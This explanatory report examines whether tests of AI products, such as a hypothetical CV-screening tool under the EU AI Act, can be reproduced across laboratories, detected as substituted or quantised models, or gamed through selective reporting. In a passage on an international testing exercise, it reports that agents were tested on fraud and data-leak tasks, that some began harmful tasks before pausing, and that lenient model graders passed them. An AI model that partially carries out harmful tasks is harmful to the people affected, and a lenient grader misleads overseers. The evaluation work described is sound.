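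Thinking Machines Lab argues that engineers can find the causes of this variation and even remove them. It rejects as "defeatism" the temptation to loosen the tolerance of a failing software test because the system is probabilistic. Its own experiment is good evidence, since its fix reduced 80 different texts to one. With such a fix in place, tests need no tolerance, because different responses to identical requests are a sign that something has changed.

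The hiring company cannot install the fix on its supplier's servers, though it could ask for a deterministic mode when it negotiates the contract. Deterministic output does not show that a tool is fair, since the tool may take five points off women's CVs every time. If employers use the tool in its normal mode, a test in deterministic mode also measures only one of the many outputs that applicants might receive. Deterministic mode is most useful for finding out why two runs disagree.

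A better safeguard is for the assessor to decide, based on potential harm, the smallest fault the test must be able to detect, such as a one-point shift in the average gap, and then choose enough runs to detect it. Averaging K runs divides the standard deviation by √K, so a tool with a standard deviation of 1.5 points needs 25 runs to match the precision of a single run of a tool with a standard deviation of 0.3. The company then has to do more testing if its tool is unstable, which gives it a reason to reduce the instability.

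Averages also conceal how much one applicant's score varies between runs. An employer normally scores each applicant once, so the applicant gets the result of a single run, not the average of 25. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting how often a system succeeds in every one of several attempts. One of their agents solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. The hiring company could similarly report how many CVs score above 70 in some runs and below it in others. If that happens to one applicant in ten, the tool is unreliable for those applicants even if the average gap stays the same.

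Unusual runs are also worth examining before they are dismissed as outliers. In the flight-delay experiment, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that ten of the 312 programs, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the task's rules on data, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation. Leaving out these ten hardly changed the spread between the pairings' averages, so a tolerance on the averages would probably have missed them. The researchers found them because they checked the code of every program, including those with ordinary scores.

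## Can a second laboratory get the same result?

A second laboratory usually has to rebuild a test before it can repeat it, and any difference in the rebuilt version can change the score. Suppose the hiring company reports an average gap of 0.6 points between the tool's scores for men's and women's CVs, and an outside laboratory finds 2.4. The tool may be unstable, or the two teams may have run different tests under the same name.

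### What the second team has to rebuild

To repeat the paired-CV test, a second laboratory needs the CVs, the job descriptions and the instructions that the company sends to the language model. It also needs the settings, such as the temperature and the maximum length of an answer, and the program that submits each CV and extracts a score from the reply. If the tool can look up employers online, the laboratory needs the same search function and web pages. It must also know how to treat a reply that contains no score and, if the test covers the tool's written comments, who or what decides whether a comment is biased.

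Small choices in how a test is run can change the result a great deal. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how government institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B, in late 2024. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore measured 89.9% accuracy and the United States 96.4%.

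The institutes exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and found two reasons their scores differed. Their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and allowed the model different amounts of text. After the institutes aligned these details, Singapore's score for the same model rose to 96.2%.

Instructions made an even larger difference on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The British institute gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The Americans asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent extra time tuning detailed instructions to the test, and got 82.7.

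None of these three scores is wrong. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to always keep the scoring rules the same, but to standardise instructions only as far as the purpose of the test requires. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do should tune the instructions to that model. In a conformity assessment, however, the laboratory must use the hiring company's instructions unchanged, because they are part of the company's product.

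### Graders and faulty test environments

The same network has since run two more exercises. Its members are nine countries and the European Union, and all except the United States took part in both. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). That exercise examined whether models follow safety rules in different languages and whether a language model can replace human graders. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) recommends checking a language model used as a grader by changing the model, the wording of its instructions and the language they are written in.

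The third exercise, in 2025, measured how unreliable language models can be as graders. Singapore ran two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages to see whether the agents would help with fraud or leak private information (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Staff at the institutes and two language models graded the results. Depending on the language, one model disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%.

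Graders sometimes disagreed about what counts as a failure. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, the human graders failed it for partial compliance, but some model graders passed it because it had not finished the task. The human graders also disagreed with one another, and some were more willing than others to mark a case as impossible to assess.

A 20% disagreement rate can change the pass rate by anywhere from zero to 20 points, depending on how many of the errors cancel out. If a model grader wrongly passes ten of 100 answers and wrongly fails ten others, the pass rate stays the same. If it wrongly passes 18 and wrongly fails two, the pass rate rises by 16 points. The model graders in this exercise were usually more lenient than people, so their errors would not cancel out. Two laboratories that used different graders could therefore report different pass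 rates for identical outputs.

The other half of the exercise used hacking puzzles. The EU's AI Office ran these tests with the British and Australian institutes (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). On one set of 79 puzzles, a keyword search found signs of a faulty test environment in 13% of one agent's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one case, the agent could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser. In another, the task description called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and this alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. A second laboratory that corrected the name would get a higher score from the same agent.

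Other changes mattered less than the institutes had expected. Removing one of the agents' tools or changing their instructions had no significant effect, and raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. A higher temperature clearly worsened the results of only one of the two agents. That agent was Model E according to the analysis but Model F according to the list of key findings, so a laboratory that relied on the list would try to reproduce the wrong result. The two agents also had different limits on how unlikely a chosen word could be, so the same temperature did not make them equally random.

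### How laboratories in other fields establish agreement

Laboratories that measure lead in water or the strength of steel faced similar problems long ago. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires them to validate their methods, estimate the uncertainty of their results and keep records detailed enough for someone to repeat the work under nearly the same conditions. Where possible, they must also compare their results with those of other laboratories.

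In an interlaboratory comparison, several laboratories test the same or matching samples. If each tests its sample several times, statisticians can separate two sources of variation:

s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

Here s_r is the standard deviation between runs in one laboratory, s_L is the standard deviation between laboratories, and s_R combines them. Suppose that for the hiring tool's average gap, s_r is 0.3 points, as in the earlier example, and s_L is 1 point. Then s_R is 1.04 points, and two laboratories' results would differ by at most about 2.9 points 19 times out of 20. That limit is larger than the company's pass mark of two points. A company that only tests its own tool can't learn s_L, however precisely it measures s_r.

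A proficiency test uses a comparison to check the laboratories themselves. The organiser sends out samples without revealing the expected result, then scores each laboratory on how close it came. One common score is

E_n = (x₁ − x₂)/√(U₁² + U₂²)

where x₁ is the laboratory's result, x₂ is the reference result, and each U is a 95% uncertainty, about twice the standard error. A score between −1 and 1 counts as agreement.

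The GSM8K results allow a rough check of this kind. After the corrections, the British result was 94.8 ± 0.6 and the American one 96.4 ± 0.5. These margins match the standard errors for the test's 1,319 questions, so doubling them gives U values of about 1.2 and 1.0. The difference of 1.6 points then gives an |E_n| of about 1.02, just outside the limit. The formula also assumes that the two uncertainties are independent, but both institutes used the same questions, which should bring their results closer together. The institutes described their results as aligned, but the organiser of a proficiency test would probably have asked them to explain the remaining difference.

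Reference materials help a laboratory find out whether its own set-up is at fault. A medical laboratory can buy blood serum with a certified cholesterol level, measure it and compare the result with the certificate.

| Practice in other fields | Nearest equivalent for AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Competence under ISO/IEC 17025 | The standard can apply to AI tests | Agreed test methods for most AI products |
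| Interlaboratory comparison | The network's joint exercises | Regular rounds, and finished products as samples |
| Proficiency test | None of the joint exercises | Expected results, and scores for the laboratories |
| Reference material | Public benchmarks and open models | Certified values with stated uncertainties |

An open model could serve as a reference material if laboratories kept an exact copy and agreed on its score. Before testing the hiring tool, a laboratory would run its paired CVs through that model. A result far from the agreed score would point to a fault in the laboratory's program rather than in the tool.

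### Singapore's tests of finished products

The joint exercises tested models and simple agents, but a conformity assessment covers a product that someone sells. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025) describes an attempt to test such products. The foundation, a subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, brought together 16 specialist testing firms and 17 organisations with applications built on language models.

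One of the products, MIND Interview's software for screening job candidates, closely resembles the hiring tool. The firm Fairly AI tested it for unfair bias by sex, race and both combined. It used the impact ratio, which is usually a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the software selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. But if the women in a pool have stronger CVs than the men, a tool could take points off every woman and still select both groups equally often. The impact ratio would then show no bias, while a paired-CV test could detect the penalty. Two laboratories asked to "test for bias" could therefore reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake.

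The pilot provides little evidence on whether testers agree. The organisers did not ask for the test results, since they wanted to learn how firms design and run tests. Changi Airport's chatbot had two testers, but one attacked it with hostile questions and the other simulated unusual customers. Three of the 17 projects reported difficulty getting repeatable results, and 13 had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Most testers used their own proprietary platforms, and some did not want to reveal much about their methods, which makes it harder for a competitor to check their work.

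Most tests also used only a few hundred cases, too few to find rare faults reliably. By the formula used earlier for false alerts, 10,000 independent prompts would reveal a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time only about 63% of the time. Catching it with 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 prompts, though a founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes in a guest article within the report that about 10,000 are enough. If two laboratories each ran 10,000 different prompts, there would be a 47% chance that only one of them found the fault.

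Participants asked for common standards that would make results consistent, which the report sums up as "same system, two testers = same outcome". They also wanted an accreditation scheme for testers. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (2025) used the pilot's lessons in a "Starter Kit" of voluntary testing guidelines. The foundation planned to keep matching companies with testers, possibly as an "assurance clinic". The consultation version of the kit covered false statements, undesirable content, data leaks and hostile attacks, but not unfair bias, the risk that Fairly AI had tested for in the screening software.

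Even a shared guideline leaves choices to the tester. In a hiring example from the kit, which the network's best practice document refers to, a business may care most about not missing strong candidates or about filtering out unqualified ones. Two laboratories that measure different goals could prefer different tools, so the provider and the laboratory need to agree on the goal before the test.

### Why independent testing works for face recognition

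NIST has tested face recognition software from many developers for more than two decades. Developers submit software that fits NIST's published interface, and NIST runs it on its own computers. The photographs come from sources such as visa applications and police records, and developers never see them. NIST tests every product on the same images, with the same rules and error measures.

These conditions remove most of the differences described above. Developers cannot choose easy photographs or train on the test set. There is no prompt to tune, and graders don't have to interpret the output because records show, with occasional labelling mistakes, which photographs belong to the same person. The face-matching company could submit its software to NIST and compare its error rate with its competitors', although NIST's photographs may differ greatly from footage of a crowded station.

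NIST makes results comparable by having one laboratory do all the testing. Nobody outside NIST can repeat the test on the same images, so the success of this approach does not show that two laboratories would agree. Confidence in the results depends on NIST's neutrality, published methods and long record.

The hiring tool meets almost none of these conditions. No neutral body holds a secret collection of CVs with agreed correct rankings, and no standard specifies which error to measure. The company can't submit its complete product, because the language model runs on the supplier's servers. A paired-CV test would remove the need for agreed rankings, since it requires only that equal CVs get equal scores. A neutral laboratory could run this test on secret CVs, but the supplier's servers would still receive them.

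NIST is trying to extend the approach to other kinds of AI. Its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) invites some participants to contribute a task with unpublished data and others to submit models. NIST will publish the scores with their uncertainties. The programme started in July 2026 with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes eventually to offer hundreds of tests. An employers' association could propose a hiring test, but the hiring company would still have no model of its own to submit.

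### What to hand over for a rerun

Until neutral laboratories can test such products, a second team depends on what the provider gives it. NIST has observed that developers' and researchers' reports often lack details needed to judge whether a result is valid. Bisconti and Galisai propose that standards require providers to supply an evaluation container, which packages the test program with the software it needs, so that others can easily rerun the test. Under their proposal, anyone who changes the original environment would document the changes.

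Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* adds details about the scoring. If a language model graded the outputs, evaluators should disclose its version and instructions, and if people graded them, the written criteria. For the hiring tool, a useful package would contain:

- the container, with the exact version of every program in it
- the name and version of the rented language model, and the dates of the tests
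- the CVs, job descriptions, instructions and settings, including the limit on answer length
- every raw output, including failed and excluded runs
- the code that extracts and calculates the scores, with the grader's version, instructions and decisions
- the number of runs, the spread of their results and all known deviations from the test plan.

If its result differs from the company's, the laboratory can use the raw outputs to look for the cause in stages. It first runs the company's scoring code on the company's outputs, which should reproduce the reported figure exactly. It then scores the same outputs with its own code or graders, and any change must come from the scoring. Finally, it runs the container to produce new outputs, and a further change points to the model, the settings or chance. The three institutes found the fault in the GSM8K test by comparing this kind of material.

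A container also copies any mistakes in the company's test code. If the code reads "7 out of 10" as 7 out of 100, both teams will get the same wrong average. The laboratory should also write its own version of the test from the written description, without looking at the company's code. This takes longer, but it will show whether the description was complete.

Annex IV does not require most of this package, but the company could include it voluntarily, and an employer could demand it before buying the tool. The container cannot include the supplier's model, so even a complete package would not give the second team access to the whole product.

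### Tests that have to stay secret

Publishing the test cases makes a rerun easier but can ruin the test. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, and a published test may end up in the training data, a problem evaluators call contamination. The model can then score well because it has seen the questions.

The hiring company could cause a similar problem without training any model. If the names in the paired CVs are public, the company can adjust its instructions to the model until those names receive equal scores, while other names might still show a gap.

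Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada proposes publishing only part of a test and keeping the rest private as a control. If the tool correctly recognised a required licence in 95% of published CVs but only 85% of private ones of the same difficulty, contamination would be a likely explanation. The department doesn't specify exactly how much of the test evaluators should withhold, but argues that it needs to be a large share because developers can use even a few published questions to generate similar training material.

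Evaluators can also put a "canary string", a unique sequence of characters, into the published files. Developers can use it to filter the files out of their training data, and a model that reproduces it was probably trained on them. But filtering depends on developers' cooperation, and the string doesn't help with copies of the questions that omit it.

Different readers can also get different amounts of detail. The public might get the method, the scoring rules and a few sample CVs, while authorities and trusted laboratories get the full set in confidence. Annex VII already works roughly like this for the face-matching company, whose notified body can see test data that competitors cannot. The hiring company has no notified body, so it would need to arrange this access by contract.

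If the laboratory owns the test and keeps the questions secret, a company that fails cannot check whether the laboratory made a mistake. The laboratory could release the failed cases after its decision so that the company can challenge the result, then replace them with new ones. The laboratory would have to show that the new cases are as difficult as the old ones, for example by running both sets on the same unchanged open model.

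## Is the system that was tested the one being sold?

A test report can be accurate and reproducible and still describe a different product from the one on sale. In April 2025, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick did well on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. But Meta had released a different version from the one on the leaderboard. The leaderboard's operators said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that the version they tested was customised to please human voters and that Meta should have made this clearer. *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the released version ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

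### What identifies a system

An assessor can identify a file by its cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from the file's contents. Changing a single parameter of a model changes its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The face-matching company can calculate its model's hash in front of the notified body without handing over the parameters. An authority could later compare that hash with the hash of the copy running in the station.

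A matching hash shows that the model file is the same, but the system may still differ. If the station's operator lowers the similarity threshold for a match, the same file produces more false alerts. A different hash may mean only that someone saved the same model in another format.

The hiring tool has more parts. The package for a second laboratory, described earlier, already includes some of them, such as the program versions, instructions and settings. To identify the version it tested, the company would also have to record:

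- the tool's own code, the program that turns a PDF into text, and the rules that turn the model's answer into a score
- the exact dated name of the rented model, and the internet address or reseller through which requests reach it
- the filters that change or block text before or after the model sees it
- any data the tool looks up, such as a list of recognised qualifications
- the options that employers can change.

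Differences between the tested system and the one being sold can change a test result. Suppose the company ran its paired-CV test with a filter that removes applicants' names, but sells the tool with the filter switched off. The tested version gives identical scores to men's and women's CVs because the model never sees the names. The test doesn't show whether the version employers use would do the same.

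The company can list all the items in one file, a manifest, and hash that file. The entry for the rented model is weak, because the model's name is only a label the supplier chose.

Ferrario (2026) argues in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* that the AI Act has no auditable criterion of its own for when two systems count as the same at a given time. Ferrario would treat them as the same if they have the same function and the same requirements for working properly, and meet those requirements to the same degree. This criterion could help an airport authority decide whether two face recognition products are worth different prices. It is too loose to show that one system's test results apply to another, because two hiring tools built on different models could score the same on a test and still differ in how they treat an applicant who wasn't in it.

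### Do suppliers serve the model they name?

Many companies rent out the same open models and can cut costs by quantising them (storing the parameters with fewer digits). *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) checked 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave measurably different answers from Meta's published models. One service differed from the original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

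Such differences still seem common. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, compared providers of one open model in pairs and could tell the providers apart in 14 of 15 cases. They attribute this to quantisation and differences in the software that runs the calculations.

Unofficial resellers are riskier. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 model services from three of them, using a program that asks set questions and compares the answers with those of known models. In 11 cases the best match was not the advertised model. Two resellers' "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched at all three resellers, but it answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly there, compared with 84% through Google's own service. The researchers could not establish the cause, but the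 match did not guarantee that the resold model would perform as well as the official one.

Ordinary benchmarks are a poor way to detect a quantised model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a quantised Llama 3 70B scored 77.8% on a general knowledge benchmark, compared with 78.2% for the original. That small difference doesn't settle whether quantisation matters here, because the hiring company's claim concerns the gap between men's and women's CVs, and a general knowledge score does not show whether that gap is the same in both versions.

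### Comparing two services

The test by Gao and colleagues needs only the text of the answers. To compare a service with a trusted copy of the model, a laboratory would proceed as follows:

1. It sends 25 prompts to both, about ten times each, with the same settings and enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. It pairs up answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same character or token.
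3. It averages these counts for pairs from the trusted copy (R), pairs from the service (S) and mixed pairs (M), and calculates D = R + S − 2M.
4. It shuffles the answers between the two groups 1,000 times and recalculates D each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a D as large as the real one, it concludes that the two differ.

If both run the same model, mixed pairs should match as often as the others, so D should be close to zero. If R and S are both 12 and M is 10, D is 4. In simulations, the test had a median detection rate of 77% for models that were quantised or had a hidden watermark. Checking a commercial service cost less than a dollar.

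The hiring company's main difficulty is getting a trusted copy to compare against, because only the supplier has an authentic copy of a closed model. The company could still compare the model it reaches through its testing access with the one that handles its customers' requests. That would show whether the two differ, but not whether either is the model the supplier named.

A positive result does not reveal the cause either, because Cai and colleagues warn that honest providers can differ when they run the same model on different software. A negative result is also weak evidence, since the test missed 18.7% of substitutions in a controlled trial in *Real Money, Fake Models*. It also wrongly flagged 4.7% of honest services in that trial.

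Partial substitution is harder still to detect. When Cai and colleagues took one in five answers from a quantised model, the test did no better than chance. A dishonest supplier could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a method designed to resist this, but only for open models.

The method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* tests for partial substitution by requesting random numbers or strings, because each model's answers follow a different pattern. With 80 requests, it detected a 30% substitution 85% of the time and raised false alarms in 1.7% of cases without substitution. The detection rate excludes a fifth of the model pairs, including closely related models, which are hard to tell apart. The method also ignores temperature changes, since they bring a reseller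 no extra profit. But temperature is part of the hiring tool that was tested, so the same model at a different temperature could pass this check and still score applicants differently.

### The best of many variants

Even when the model tested is the one sold, a company can test many versions and report only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some developers test unreleased variants in private and publish a score only for the one they chose. Meta tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

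Publishing only the highest score from several variants inflates the published score even if all the variants are equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus a random error with standard deviation σ. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of N scores exceeds the true score by c × σ on average, where c grows with N.

| Variants tested | c | Average inflation if σ is 10 points |
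|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

A σ of 10 is consistent with an experiment in which Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of roughly 20 points, and four other models ranked between them.

The hiring company could benefit in the same way. Suppose it writes ten versions of its instructions, each producing a true average gap of 2.4 points between men's and women's CVs, above the two-point limit for passing. With a standard deviation of 0.3 points between runs, a single run has about a 9% chance of passing, but if each version is run once, the chance that at least one passes is about 62%.

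LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any developer may test several variants and that it had published this policy in March 2024. It also says the scores of the identical copies differ by no more than ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but a developer who picks the best of several scores benefits from that noise.

LMArena has a stronger case about the size of the effect. The paper estimated the gain by simulation, but its text gives about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena objects that the result depends on an arbitrary choice of variance, and puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, so testing 27 variants would have gained Meta about 10 points.

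LMArena adds that the gain disappears as new votes arrive, and that helping developers find their best model is good. Willison objected to an earlier reply because it did not address the incentive to enter dozens of models and hide all the scores but one. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allow several private variants, but a score remains preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. Developers who want a score ready at launch must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release (Arena, 2026). If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it has been tested again.

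Fresh votes are a good remedy, but a conformity assessment has no equivalent, so the result in the technical file stays the same unless someone repeats the test. Annex IV requires all test reports, but the company could argue that this excludes its tests of the nine discarded versions because those were different systems.

### Linking the result to the system

Four techniques could make it harder to falsify such evidence or present it selectively. The AI Act requires none of them, and the research on them describes proposals and prototypes rather than routine use by assessors.

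The easiest safeguard is to register the test in advance. The company deposits a hash of its manifest with an outside body, along with the test plan, the number of runs and the pass mark, and must then report the result whatever it is. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* does part of this by fixing the number of requests and the thresholds before contacting the suspect service.

The hiring company could still try its ten versions in private and register the winner. But the winner's true gap would remain 2.4 points, so it would fail a single registered run about nine times in ten. The outside body should also supply CVs that the company has not seen. The main drawback is reduced flexibility, since the company has to explain any later change to the plan.

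Signed logs protect the record of a test. The software records each input, output, setting and time, and adds the hash of the previous entry to each new one. The company signs the final hash and deposits it with someone else. If anyone later alters or deletes an entry, the hashes no longer match. This takes almost no computing time. Buscemi and colleagues include tamper-evident logs among their checks, but those logs cover a system's actions and decisions, not test records. A log omits any test that the company ran without it, and it records whatever model name the supplier gives.

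Secure hardware can certify which model was tested. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes running the test in a protected area of a processor whose memory even the computer's owner cannot read. The hardware first signs a statement of which software it has started. The model's owner and the auditor check this statement, then send the model and the test in encrypted form, so neither sees the other's material. The hardware runs the test and signs a second statement that links the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the data. This certificate covers only the tested copy unless customers also use the model on similar hardware, which will not run a model with a different hash.

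The prototype ran a small Llama model at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 cost on an unprotected graphics chip. The paper's own figure of 21.7 times leaves out the cost of the protection. A paired-CV test with 200 pairs, ten runs and 1,000 tokens per CV would cost about $232 instead of $5. The company could afford that, but the test would take 25 days on one machine. Graphics chips with built-in protection are much faster. Cai and colleagues found that the protection reduced the output of one such chip by 3% when it was busy and 15% when it handled one request at a time.

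Schnabl and colleagues had to compress the model by quantising it to fit the prototype's limited memory. The quantised model scored 51.4% on a knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for a less compressed version run with different settings. The hardware can certify that a quantised model came from the original, but not that the two behave alike, so an auditor who tests the quantised model and a customer who uses the original are again dealing with different systems. Users must also trust the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to attack such hardware. The hiring company would also need its supplier to take part.

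Cryptographic proofs avoid the need to trust a manufacturer. The supplier first publishes a commitment to its model, which works much like a hash. With each output, it supplies a mathematical proof that the committed model produced that output from the given input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model's parameters. However, the proofs are slow to compute. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image recognition model, and they considered such methods too slow for large language models.

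At that speed, proving the results for 3,000 photographs would take one machine 85 days. The face-matching company might be able to spread the work over many machines, but it has little need for such proofs because it holds its own model and can show an assessor the hash in seconds.

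## Does the evidence still hold after an update?

A test result describes one version of a system, and most software changes after sale. The hiring company may reword its instructions to the language model, or its supplier may replace the model. The face-matching company may retrain its software on newer photographs. After each change, someone has to decide whether the old test reports still apply. The AI Act addresses the narrower question of whether the change requires a new conformity assessment.

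### When a change is "substantial"

Under Article 3(23) of the Act, a change made after a system is sold or first used is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and if it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if only the current customer will go on using the system.

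The definition does not explain when a change "affects" compliance. It could cover any change that moves the error rate, or only one that makes the system too inaccurate to comply. The Act's preamble, which Ferrario quotes, is broader. It mentions changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, traces the concept of "substantial modification" to general EU product law. The Commission's *Blue Guide* to that law treats a modified product as new only if, among other things, the type of hazard has changed or the risk has increased. The AI Act's definition has no such condition, so even an improvement might count as a substantial modification. When a product does count as new, the guide does not require the manufacturer to repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect.

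One of Schnurr's examples resembles the hiring tool. A retailer buys software that ranks outside applicants for entry-level shop jobs, then uses it to choose employees for promotion. The retailer also feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. These changes are probably a substantial modification, so under Article 25 the retailer would become the provider of the modified system and would have to assess it.

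Schnurr leaves four smaller changes open:

- The retailer uses the software for all its vacancies, not only entry-level ones.
- It retrains the software on the past year's applications.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one, which noticeably changes the software's accuracy.

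Whether the evidence still holds depends largely on whether the change was foreseen in the first assessment. Schnurr asks the Commission for criteria and for lists of changes that do and do not require a new assessment, like those that already exist for medical device software. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series in which Schnurr's paper appeared. They would benefit from a high threshold for reassessment, but the paper does not propose one.

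In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission promised guidelines on substantial modification. Schnurr described them as still forthcoming in June 2026, and they did not appear to be out by early December. Until then, providers can look for hints in guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products that defines substantial modification in nearly the same way. The final version of that guidance is out, according to *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. Schnurr reports that the draft criteria were whether an update makes new kinds of attack possible or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. Similar criteria could work for AI, but criteria designed for security cannot determine how much change in a hiring tool's bias to allow.

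### Changes planned in advance

A provider can avoid a new assessment by planning its updates. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn after sale is not substantial if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The hiring tool does not learn in use, so this exemption does not cover it. But the definition of substantial modification excludes any change the provider foresaw or planned, whatever the type of system.

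In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, Annex IV requires the provider to describe each planned change and its effect on performance in detail. The provider must also explain the technical measures that will keep the system compliant and include signed test reports covering the planned changes. A statement that the provider "may adopt newer models" should therefore not be enough.

Schnurr observes that providers have a strategic choice, because a broader first assessment leaves fewer changes to assess later. A notified body could reject a vague plan from the face-matching company, but under internal control the hiring company approves its own plan, and nobody outside has to read it before the updates begin.

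### What the notified body reviews

The face-matching company must tell its notified body about planned changes even if they may turn out to be harmless, so this duty covers more than substantial modifications. The notified body can approve a change and add a supplement to the certificate instead of requiring a new conformity assessment. It also reviews changes to the quality management system and the list of products that system covers.

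Certificates expire after at most four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I products. The notified body can extend them by up to the same period each time, but only after a reassessment. A supplement is valid only as long as its certificate is.

The maker of the gas appliance follows slightly different rules. The amended Article 43(3) applies several parts of Annex VII to products in Section A, including the review of changes to the quality management system, but not the point on changes to the AI system itself. The maker therefore has to look to gas appliance law for the procedure for those changes, although a substantial modification still requires a new assessment.

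Under internal control, the hiring company receives no certificate, so nothing expires. It can rely on its first assessment until it makes a substantial modification, and it decides for itself whether a change is substantial.

### Is it still the same system?

Philosophers have long asked when an object that changes piece by piece stops being the same object. Ferrario applies that question to the AI Act in a paper from May 2026. A system remains the same over time, on this account, if three things stay the same:

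1. its function, such as ranking job applicants
2. its "trustworthiness profile", the list of requirements it has to meet to work properly in its setting, such as accuracy and fairness
3. its "trustworthiness level", a measure of how well it meets those requirements overall.

Ferrario argues that the Act already contains most of this. The conformity assessment fixes the purpose and the requirements, monitoring checks whether the system still meets them, and a substantial modification ends the system's legal identity. The Act does not specify how to measure the overall level. Ferrario proposes a combined score with a few broad steps, so that small fluctuations leave the score unchanged and a fall to a lower step prompts a new assessment.

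The paper's main example is software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After a disease outbreak, the provider retrains it every night for about a month, adds rules to reduce differences between age groups, and changes how it explains its decisions. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists that it is the same system. Ferrario concludes that it probably is not, unless the provider planned the changes, because the new fairness rules and explanations alter the profile. Stable accuracy is therefore not enough to establish that a system is still the same. The conclusion is awkward because a provider that makes its software fairer creates a new system and may face a new assessment, which it could avoid by leaving a known bias alone.

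The criterion works reasonably well for retraining. If the face-matching company retrains its software on newer photographs, the function and the profile stay the same, and the company can measure whether the level has changed.

A new prompt is harder to assess because the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. If the hiring company adds one sentence to its instructions telling the model to prefer applicants without career breaks, the tool may give lower scores to parents who took time off, even though the model, the function and the list of requirements are unchanged. Ferrario's criterion would detect this only if the fairness measure included people with career breaks. Schnurr's list of changes that may alter a system's risks includes revised prompts that unlock new capabilities.

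The main limit of the argument is that it cannot justify keeping the old test reports when the company replaces the language model. Under Ferrario's criterion, the hiring tool could run on an entirely different model and still be the same system, as long as its function, profile and level all match. But the company cannot know the new level until it has tested the new model, so it needs new test reports to apply the criterion.

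Ferrario's combined score would also allow a temporary decline in one quality if the others remained high. The Act's requirements apply separately, so a tool that becomes more accurate must still keep bias within the limits of Article 10. Providers would choose the score's weights, though they would have to disclose and justify them. If a provider gave fairness a low weight, its tool could become much less fair without falling to a lower step. Ferrario hoped that a binding Commission template for monitoring plans, due in February 2026, would encourage standard measurements, but the Omnibus replaced it with guidance due by 2 September 2027.

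### When the supplier changes the model

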